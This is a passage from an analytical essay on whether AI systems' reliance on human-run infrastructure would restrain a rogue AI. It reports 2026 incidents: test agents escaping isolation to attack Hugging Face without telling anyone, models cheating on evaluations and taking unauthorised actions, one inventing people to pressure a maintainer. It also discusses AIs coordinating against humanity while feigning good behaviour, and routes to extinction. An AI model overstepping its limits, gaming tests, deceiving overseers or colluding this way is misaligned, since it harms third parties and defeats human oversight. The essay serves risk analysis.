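Neither warning proves much alone, so the defenders need information from several companies' networks. Companies might hesitate to give a competitor's AI that access. The defenders in the story also have time, because LogiCore-7 prepares slowly. An AI that attacked as soon as it found a weakness would leave fewer traces.

Thiessen points out in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* that an AI defending someone's home can't just wait there for an attack, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy the defender's chip with a laser. He thinks the defender would have to monitor and control a hugely outsized part of the world to be safe. This may overstate the problem for AIs that all rely on the same grid, since they could divide the work of watching it. But they would also have to watch for threats to the people who run the grid,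 such as an order for dangerous DNA at a distant laboratory.

Once other AI systems noticed an attack, they would have to find out who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which players acted as senior US security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. According to RAND, they did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in the game, when the agents were already spreading through the world's computer systems.

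AIs might identify the attacker faster than people could. But an attacker could plant false evidence against a rival, and a defender that believed it might disable an AI that would have helped. Even if the defenders identified the right model, they would have to find every copy, as Krueger warned.

### Permission to act

A defensive AI that finds the attacker may not be legally allowed to act against it. The post on blitz attacks expects this to be a serious handicap, because the people or companies that own defensive AIs would be liable if those AIs broke the law. The attacker could break into any server, steal money and use it to hire people. Defenders would have some advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff, public trust and help from the authorities, but these might not be enough.

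The handicap would depend on who ran the defensive AI. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' own computers. The police have wider powers, but only within their own territory and only after someone has broken a law. An army can operate abroad, but the other country might treat this as an act of war. The attacking AI's owner could also object, because they wanted it to succeed or didn't believe it was dangerous.

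Steven Byrnes, who imagined an AI living off solar panels, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, the well-behaved AIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this.

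The options he thinks might work are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building such AIs, build a massive defence system after an AI disaster, or rely on friendly AIs that don't accept correction from people. Those friendly AIs wouldn't need permission, but if people had misjudged one of them, they would have no way to stop it.

Governments could pass a more modest law, such as one that let approved AIs disconnect a server for an hour if it was attacking a power plant, while a person reviewed the evidence. A mistake would then mean an hour of lost work. But this would help only against attacks from a known server, and only if the attacker's country had agreed to it.

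### Who bears the cost

AI systems that are allowed to fight a dangerous AI aren't obliged to do so. Fighting could use up a defender's computing time, reveal its abilities or make it the next target. If one defender is enough, each has a reason to hope that another will volunteer. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, players left the work to others most in games where one contributor was enough.

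Suppose each AI loses 30 in a catastrophe, any one of them could certainly prevent it, and doing so costs 2. They can't communicate, so each acts with some probability. In the stable outcome where they all use the same probability, each must do equally well by acting or waiting. If there are *n* AIs, the chance that nobody acts is then

(2/30)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that no AI acts is about 0.4% for two AIs and 6% for nineteen. The larger group is less safe because each AI in it acts only 14% of the time. The 6% risk is still fairly small because each AI would lose much more in a catastrophe than by preventing one. If each AI lost 15 by acting, the chance that none of the nineteen acted would be about 48%.

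AIs that could communicate might do much better by agreeing in advance on whose turn it was, or by sharing the burden. People could also pay them. The problem is harder when no AI is sure it can succeed. An AI that would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points saves itself an expected 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would lose by acting. All nineteen might therefore hold back, even if they could have stopped the attack together.

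### Stopping it in time

A defence is only as good as its weakest part if the attacker can choose where to strike. The post on blitz attacks recommends several layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. But it warns that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one field that is enough for a takeover. The same applies to an attacker trying to cause a catastrophe. If the defenders would stop 99% of attacks on the power grid and 60% of attacks with a virus, an AI that knew this would use a virus and have a 40% chance of success. The post rates attackers as already having a strong advantage in biology, though it describes its ratings as speculative.

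Faster AI wouldn't necessarily close this gap. A defender might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the virus spread. Speed would help a defender more with software, because a repair can be copied to millions of machines in minutes if the machines are still connected and accept it.

It is also unclear whether anyone could shut down the attacker itself. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Many players in the RAND exercise thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread that far. In a separate analysis for RAND, Vermeer, who worked on that exercise,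 considers sending a specialised "hunter/killer" AI after a rogue one. He finds the idea speculative and doubts that existing technical tools would be reliable against a rogue AI that had spread around the world.

Another RAND paper, however, is hopeful about protecting US infrastructure from a future superintelligence, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*. That post says that if people could stop a superintelligence in the act, they would also be safe from one controlled by a criminal or a hostile state, and could even let anyone download a powerful AI. Such a defense would be an enormous achievement, which is some reason to doubt that it will come soon.

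Spare transformers, stored food and good masks help protect people even if no one can identify the attacker, and AIs that wanted the power to stay on would have a reason to help people prepare them. These preparations wouldn't prevent every attack, but they could keep some from becoming catastrophes.

### Standing aside or joining in

The nineteen other AIs might not want to help stop the attack, so counting them all as defenders overstates the opposition. An AI with a short planning horizon has little reason to spend resources preventing a disaster that will come after the period it cares about. Another might hope that the attack would weaken its rivals and wrongly expect to survive it. AIs from the same company might share whatever flaw led the first one to attack.

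Other AI systems might also take the attacker's side. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs were willing to coordinate against them. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to run more. They might behave well until they were strong enough to win, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail.

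Karnofsky deliberately assumes the AIs want to overthrow humanity together, and leaves why they would for later. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks having many AIs is enough to keep people safe. It applies less to a lone exception, whose plans might be as unwelcome to the other AIs as to people.

A coalition of AIs would at first need human workers as much as a single AI does. But it could pool its members' robots, chips and power plants, and so might be able to do without people sooner than any member could alone. Cooperation could therefore end the shared dependence on people that made these AIs useful as defenders.

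### Damage from the defence

If other AI systems do fight an attacker, they or people might shut down large parts of the internet to contain it. Vermeer expects that this would severely disrupt essential services but not be fully effective, because the internet has so many alternative routes. A hunter/killer AI sent after the attacker could escape control or cause unintended harm. Defenders that needed the grid would try to avoid damaging it, but they might accept a 10% chance of wrecking it if they were sure the attacker would otherwise wreck it.

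False alarms could make this worse. Suppose one AI in a thousand is planning an attack, and a test is right 99% of the time about both dangerous and harmless systems. The test would probably catch the dangerous one, but it would also flag about ten of the 999 harmless ones. If defenders attacked every AI it flagged, about ten of their eleven targets would be innocent. An innocent AI that expected this might strike first, which would seem to confirm the test result.

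Defenders could respond more gently by isolating a suspected AI while people investigated. But a very fast attack might not leave time for an investigation, and the faster the defenders had to act, the less chance people would have to correct them. An AI that could watch every network and was authorized to disable any rival within seconds would also be well placed to cause a catastrophe itself, and the other AIs might be too weak to stop it.

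## How differently AI systems behave in the same situation

The chance of an exception depends partly on how much AI systems differ. If they all weigh risks in much the same way, seeing one hold back is a reason to expect the others to do so too, but if they vary widely, a large group will probably contain one that doesn't. Nobody has watched an AI decide whether to cause a catastrophe, so the evidence comes from lesser misconduct, mostly in tests of hacking ability during 2026.

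### Hundreds of copies and one refusal

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves over many steps, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into some of the systems that run its service and copied private files. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Cotra and two other researchers worked at OpenAI for six days.

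Many of the other 500 agents had probably stopped running before the attack began, so they were not necessarily objectors. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours by then, over 90% joined in, so at most 53 held back. METR describes only one agent that refused outright. It recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay away.

A few others limited what they did. One agent decided that deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines would be unethical, but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

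None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to reach a person but didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead. The agent that came closest to resisting found a private key and urged the others to contain the leak.

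The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most helped anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that other AI systems would stop one that dependence on human-run infrastructure didn't restrain. However, nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, and the attack didn't threaten anything they needed. Agents from a rival company, or agents whose own power supply was at risk, might have behaved differently.

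The agents also influenced each other. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share was over 90%. A single agent had earlier handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. The 700 attackers' choices were therefore closer to one decision that spread than to 700 independent decisions.

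### How much the situation mattered

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never reached the message board, even though all the agents came from the same few models and were taking the same test. Their tasks explain much of the difference. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

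The same model can also behave very differently depending on its instructions and the software it runs with. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A company that tests a model only under those conditions could badly misjudge how it behaves under others.

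The incident allows only a rough comparison between models. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release made up about 95% of the attackers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, made up about 5%. Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts METR received from agents that had encountered the board. These figures imply that around three in ten of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with six in ten of the others. But the two groups may have been running at different times, so the gap could have little to do with their attitudes.

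METR's count of objectors is also uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about and describe bad behaviour too kindly, so an unbiased reader might have found the agents' conduct worse. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that these terms were too restrictive for an independent inquiry.

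### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to pass their test. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI label each agent's reasons, often more than one. Ninety-seven wanted to learn about the program that would score them or get access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

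The attack was a mistake even by the agents' own standards. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. An AI system can therefore do serious harm for a trivial reason, because of a false belief it could have corrected by asking someone.

Agents in an earlier round of the same test had also damaged something they depended on, using a shared software store so heavily that it crashed on July 4. OpenAI investigated the failure and replaced the store, which erased the messages agents had left there. No agent seems to have intended the crash. On a larger scale, a reckless system might similarly overload a power grid without deciding to attack it.

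Training probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the training, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a program found the original and copied it. Training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely.

METR's investigation didn't cover the model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs produce this kind of misconduct and whether a developer's remedies would work. If ordinary training methods cause the misconduct, models from other companies could develop the same behavior.

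### Different models in the same test

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models from more than one company. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

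In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to add malicious code to public software and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

AISI later tested, entirely in simulation, whether models would attack the software supply chain (software that other people install) without being asked. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often than the company's earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI had again switched off the filters, and it tested a pre-release version of Astra.

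Milder misconduct is more evenly spread across models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), an automated monitor looked for agents that broke the rules of a hacking task or went outside its scope. Every model studied did so at times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five of them.

| Test | Model | Runs with misconduct |
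|---|---|---|
| Action against real people or organisations | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Action against real people or organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Action against real people or organisations | Five other models together | 0 of 44 |
| Unrequested attack in a simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| Unrequested attack in a simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| Cheating on hacking tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
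| Cheating on hacking tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Cheating on hacking tasks | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Cheating on hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Cheating on hacking tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The highest cheating rate is less than twice the lowest, but Mythos 5's rate of action against real targets is about seven times Sol's. If the two models had been equally prone to such action, a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos would have occurred by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. AISI also says that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

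The five models that showed no misconduct may have had too few runs for any to appear. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model as prone to misconduct as Mythos 5 would show none in nine runs about 12% of the time.

AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall as models became more capable. It concludes that training methods strongly influence how often a model cheats. The models also cheated in different ways. For example, some searched for solutions online, while others attacked computers that weren't part of the task. This suggests that a safeguard against one model's most common form of cheating might do little to prevent another's.

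A model's rank can change from one test to the next. Sol cheated more often than Mythos Preview but was much less likely than the later Mythos 5 to act against real people. OpenAI and AISI also seem to disagree about Astra. OpenAI's documentation for Astra says it stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does, and one of OpenAI's tests was a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding tool. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says Astra is less likely to violate security and safety restrictions.

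Both results could be right, because a model can be safer in everyday work and more dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose Astra misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and Sol in 0.2%, while in situations like AISI's simulation both misbehave at the rates found there. Astra would then misbehave more often overall if more than about 0.4% of its work resembled the simulation. An average over ordinary tasks could therefore hide a system that behaves worse in the rare situations that matter here.

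### From misconduct to catastrophe

We can't infer from the 29.2% rate how likely Astra is to cause a catastrophe. AISI removed safeguards to see what the models could do, and nobody would have died if the simulated attack had succeeded. An AI that will plant malicious code to finish a task might still refuse to help kill people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wouldn't even send a misleading email after one of them objected.

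AISI also can't be sure its agents knew when they were dealing with real people. Some may have thought everything they saw was part of the exercise. That would make their intentions less alarming, but an AI that mistakes the real world for a test can still do real damage.

These tests also don't show whether infrastructure deterrence works. None of the attacks would have cut off the agents' own electricity, so even an agent that cared a great deal about its power supply had no reason to hold back.

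Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from these rates would require knowing how often AI systems meet such situations outside tests and how often their misconduct would cause a catastrophe. For example, if AI systems performed 10 million tasks a day, one task in a thousand resembled AISI's simulation, and one attack in a million led to a catastrophe, Astra's rate would mean about one catastrophe a year. If only one attack in a billion did so, there would be about one in a thousand years. Using Sol's rate instead of Astra's changes the answer by less than a factor of five. All the figures except the two measured rates are invented, and they affect the result much more than the choice between those rates.

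Small tests are also poor at ruling out rare behaviour. Even if all 122 of AISI's runs had gone well, the true rate of misconduct could still have been 2%. A tester would need about 3 million clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Good test results therefore can't establish that no exception exists, and a single bad run might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A bad result can, however, show that a particular kind of misconduct is possible.

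### Shared mistakes

AI systems from different companies still resemble each other in many ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

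Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often respond in nearly the same way even to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver.

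The earlier example, in which twenty AI systems estimated their odds of surviving without people, assumed that their errors were independent. Under that assumption, there was a 12% chance that at least one would overestimate its odds badly enough to attack. If all twenty made the same error, the chance would fall to 0.6%, but they would then all want to attack at once. Common training data could plausibly produce such an error, for instance if the published records of chip factories left out the same unwritten skills.

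It is less clear that AI systems share the same restraint. AISI's measurements of what models do vary much more between models than Kim and colleagues' measurements of what models know. Companies train their models on similar text but use their own methods to shape how the models behave. AI systems might therefore have the same blind spots but differ considerably in what they are willing to do. If so, one system could be willing to attack, and the others could all fail to notice because of a shared blind spot.

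### Random failures and directed ones

A group of similar AI systems could also produce an exception by chance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. The researchers gave models the same task repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

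incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues measured how incoherent AI models' mistakes are. A model that makes the same mistake every time has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes go in different directions and cancel out on average has an incoherence of 1. In all the tasks and leading models they studied, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. The researchers expect future AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a harmful goal consistently.

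If AI systems tend to fail erratically, a deliberate plan to destroy humanity becomes less likely, since a plan with hundreds of steps requires an AI to keep to the same purpose throughout. But dependence on people doesn't restrain an erratic AI, because it isn't weighing whether to attack or wait. The number of times a model is run also matters more. Testers will probably see a failure early if it happens every time, but if a model does something terrible in one run out of a million, they probably won't see it until millions of people are using the model.

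The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this picture very well. The agents worked toward one aim for days, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join. Individual agents often didn't clearly understand how the attack would help them, but the group kept going. When an agent ran out of time, others could continue from its notes. A group of agents may therefore be more persistent than any of its members, and testing one model at a time wouldn't show this.

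### Patience and attitudes to risk

Researchers have asked models to choose between imaginary payments, as economists do with people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people, and that GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred the earlier reward. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) tested 30 models and found that some avoided risk while others sought it. Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it more cautious. These models are now old, but the results show that AI systems with broadly similar training can differ in patience and attitude to risk, the two traits that matter most for infrastructure deterrence.

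Other evidence suggests convergence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more similar preferences. They also found that GPT-4o's choices about delayed sums of money fitted a hyperbolic curve better than the constant discount factor in Thompson's model. With hyperbolic discounting, a reward after *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience.

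If an AI discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, a reward a year away is worth half as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten years away is worth about 9% as much. With a constant discount factor of one half per year, the reward ten years away would be worth only 0.1% as much. An AI that discounts hyperbolically therefore still gives some weight to losing its power supply in the distant future.

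But this AI may also change its mind as an opportunity approaches. If it can have 10 units in five years or 15 in six, these are now worth 10/6 = 1.7 and 15/7 = 2.1, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. Five years later, the 10 units are available immediately and the other reward is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so it takes the 10. If people asked it about a distant opportunity to attack, it might sincerely say that it preferred restraint, but still attack when the opportunity came.

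Choices between imaginary sums of money are also weak evidence of what an AI would do when it had something at stake. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged are better evidence. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test, because the results might help others. The agents recruited for these experiments usually had little working time left, so they had less to lose.

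Copies of the same model didn't all respond the same way. One agent cancelled its own experiment because it put the chance of benefit below 5% and the risk of failing its task at perhaps more than 20%. Another had a lot of time left and hesitated to give it up, but agreed after others pressed it. It believed it had already spoiled its own chance of passing, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The two agents may therefore have had the same attitude to risk but different prospects. Either way, a developer that had watched only the first agent would have expected much more caution than the second one showed.

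### How many systems have to hold back

About ten companies train models at or near the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. Each has several models with different training, some of which are never released. OpenAI's incident involved a research model and a released one, and a third model, also internal, later used what the earlier agents had left behind to get back into OpenAI's systems. If each company has three to five models that differ enough to count separately, there are roughly 30 to 50 AI systems near the frontier.

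The more systems there are, the safer each one has to be. To keep the chance of at least one failure at 1%, each of ten independent systems could have a risk of at most about 0.1%. The limit would be about 0.025% each for 40 systems and 0.001% for 1,000. Real systems share some of their flaws, so these limits are stricter than necessary, but nobody knows by how much.

A thousand systems is a realistic number because anyone can download and run open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. If that is right, a dangerous ability that first appeared in one company's model could be available a few months later to anyone with enough computing power. Thousands of people could then retrain a model with that ability for their own purposes, and nobody could recall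 the copies. Most of these versions would share the original's knowledge and many of its habits, but people could deliberately change their goals, which might produce an exception much sooner than random variation would.

The delay could still be useful. Companies with more advanced models could spend those months fixing software and preparing other defences, and a developer that found a dangerous ability in its model could decide not to publish the model. An open-weight model also needs expensive hardware to run at full strength, which limits how many people can use it for anything ambitious. Only systems able to cause a catastrophe have to hold back, and there might be none today, however many models are near the frontier.

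## Whether one AI system could cause a catastrophe alone

If a catastrophe takes several AI systems working together, a single exception is much less dangerous. Suppose again that there are twenty independent systems, and that dependence on people has a 1% chance of failing to restrain each one. The chance that at least one is unrestrained is 18%, but the chance is only 1.7% for at least two and 0.1% for at least three. If every route to a catastrophe needed three unrestrained systems, dependence would protect people fairly well even though it sometimes failed.

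Requiring more systems for an attack lowers the risk only if the systems fail independently. If one shared flaw could make all twenty fail at once, the risk would be 1% however many systems the attack needed.

Copies of an AI that share a set of goals count as one system, so a system acting alone could still have a large workforce. It might also have human helpers who didn't know what they were helping with.

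### Three levels of harm

How much a lone AI could do depends on what it is trying to break. In a regional outage, power or computing fails across a country or two, and people restore it within hours or days with outside help. In an industrial collapse, electricity and chip production stop over most of the world for long enough that AI systems can't keep running. Extinction means nobody is left. Only the last two count as catastrophes here.

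An AI could destroy its own support at the second level, with billions of people still alive. A smaller disaster might be enough to cut off its supply of new chips, since damage to a few key firms could stop production even if the power stayed on elsewhere.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that global disruption doesn't imply the collapse of civilization, and that collapse doesn't imply extinction, so each step needs its own evidence. Someone who shows that an AI could black out a continent still has to explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat a permanent loss of human influence as a separate outcome, which could happen without any disaster.

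They split the risk into two factors. If *p* is the chance that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent loss, the risk of a permanent loss by this route is

*p*(1 − *Q*).

They give no values for *p* or *Q*. If, for illustration, *p* were 10% and *Q* were 95%, the risk of permanent loss would be 0.5%. But an AI that depends on the grid would lose its power in most of that 10% of cases, including those where people recovered after thirty years. It therefore has reason to fear many disasters short of extinction, and an AI that doesn't fear those disasters is a cause for concern.

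### Two accidents that spread

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Windows computers that installed it crashed and couldn't restart normally. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, and by the end of the month it reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online.

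On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds. According to European investigators, rising voltage caused generators to disconnect to protect themselves, which raised the voltage further and made others disconnect. Operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, and had restored almost all of the supply by early the next morning. A data center with 48 hours of fuel could have run through the whole blackout.

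In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, CrowdStrike's update caused a common-mode failure, because millions of machines failed from the same weakness without infecting each other. The Iberian blackout was mostly propagation, in which each failure helped cause the next. Common-mode failure is more worrying where people rely on distance to protect them. Suppose a collapse requires ten separate regional grids to fail together, and an AI has a 50% chance of disabling each. If the outcomes are independent, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If all ten grids run software with the same flaw, it could succeed 50% of the time.

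Both accidents show that damage can spread faster than anyone can react, and that one careless party can cause it. They also show that a lot more has to go wrong before an outage becomes a collapse. The rest of Europe kept its power. CrowdStrike's fault left the hardware intact, and the repair was simple, though technicians often had to make it at each machine.

However, nobody was trying to prevent these repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how broken communications can delay repairs, which in turn keeps communications down. An attacker could try to cause this by striking again during the recovery, or by damaging equipment that takes years to replace. If every neighbouring country had also lost power, Spain and Portugal would have had to restart without imported electricity. Smith and colleagues found that players in the RAND exercise wanted tougher infrastructure and a detailed response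 plan before any such crisis, which suggests that they didn't expect to recover well by improvising.

The two cases are therefore better evidence against an accidental collapse than against a deliberate one. Nobody knows how widespread or how long an outage would have to be before people could no longer restart the system.

### What one model can do to a network

In April 2026, an AI model completed a simulated attack on a company's whole network for the first time. AISI built the exercise, The Last Ones, and estimates that its 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

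In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had done better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower matters more here because it centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The earlier version had got stuck among the exercise's ordinary office computers.

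These networks were small and nobody was defending them. AISI gave the models access at the start and did not penalize them for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

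Most of OpenAI's published evidence bears on the first condition. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate assessment done with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed most of the challenges, and breaking into a browser is a much smaller feat than keeping a continent's power off for months.

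The difference between taking over one network and causing a catastrophe is partly scale, and a single AI system can attack many networks at once. A person would need about ten working years to attack a thousand networks like AISI's, but a thousand copies of one model could attempt them all at the same time. If 3 in 10 attempts succeeded, the AI would take over about 300 networks. Real power companies are better protected and use different equipment, so the true figure might be far lower. It is also unclear whether losing 300 power companies would cause a collapse or a series of regional outages that the other 700 could help to end.

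AI models are also quickly getting better at hacking. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the trend can't show whether a model could sustain an attack for months against people fighting back.

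More systems will probably gain these skills. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

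### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Extinction is much harder to cause than a blackout. For RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied how much harder. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

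The researchers looked first at nuclear war. An AI might influence one if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived leaders with false messages or sensor data, or if it gained control of weapons without permission. But using all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. Exploding them over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

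RAND found disease harder to dismiss as an extinction threat, though it could neither show that the threat was likely nor rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost completely lethal, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

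The climate route surprised the RAND team most, because it seemed to refute their hypothesis. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise this production and hide it from monitors. Even a secret industry making 10 million tonnes a year would need 30 years to produce 300 million. The team also couldn't say what AI would contribute that a human conspiracy lacked.

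Vermeer lists four things an AI would need for any of this:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
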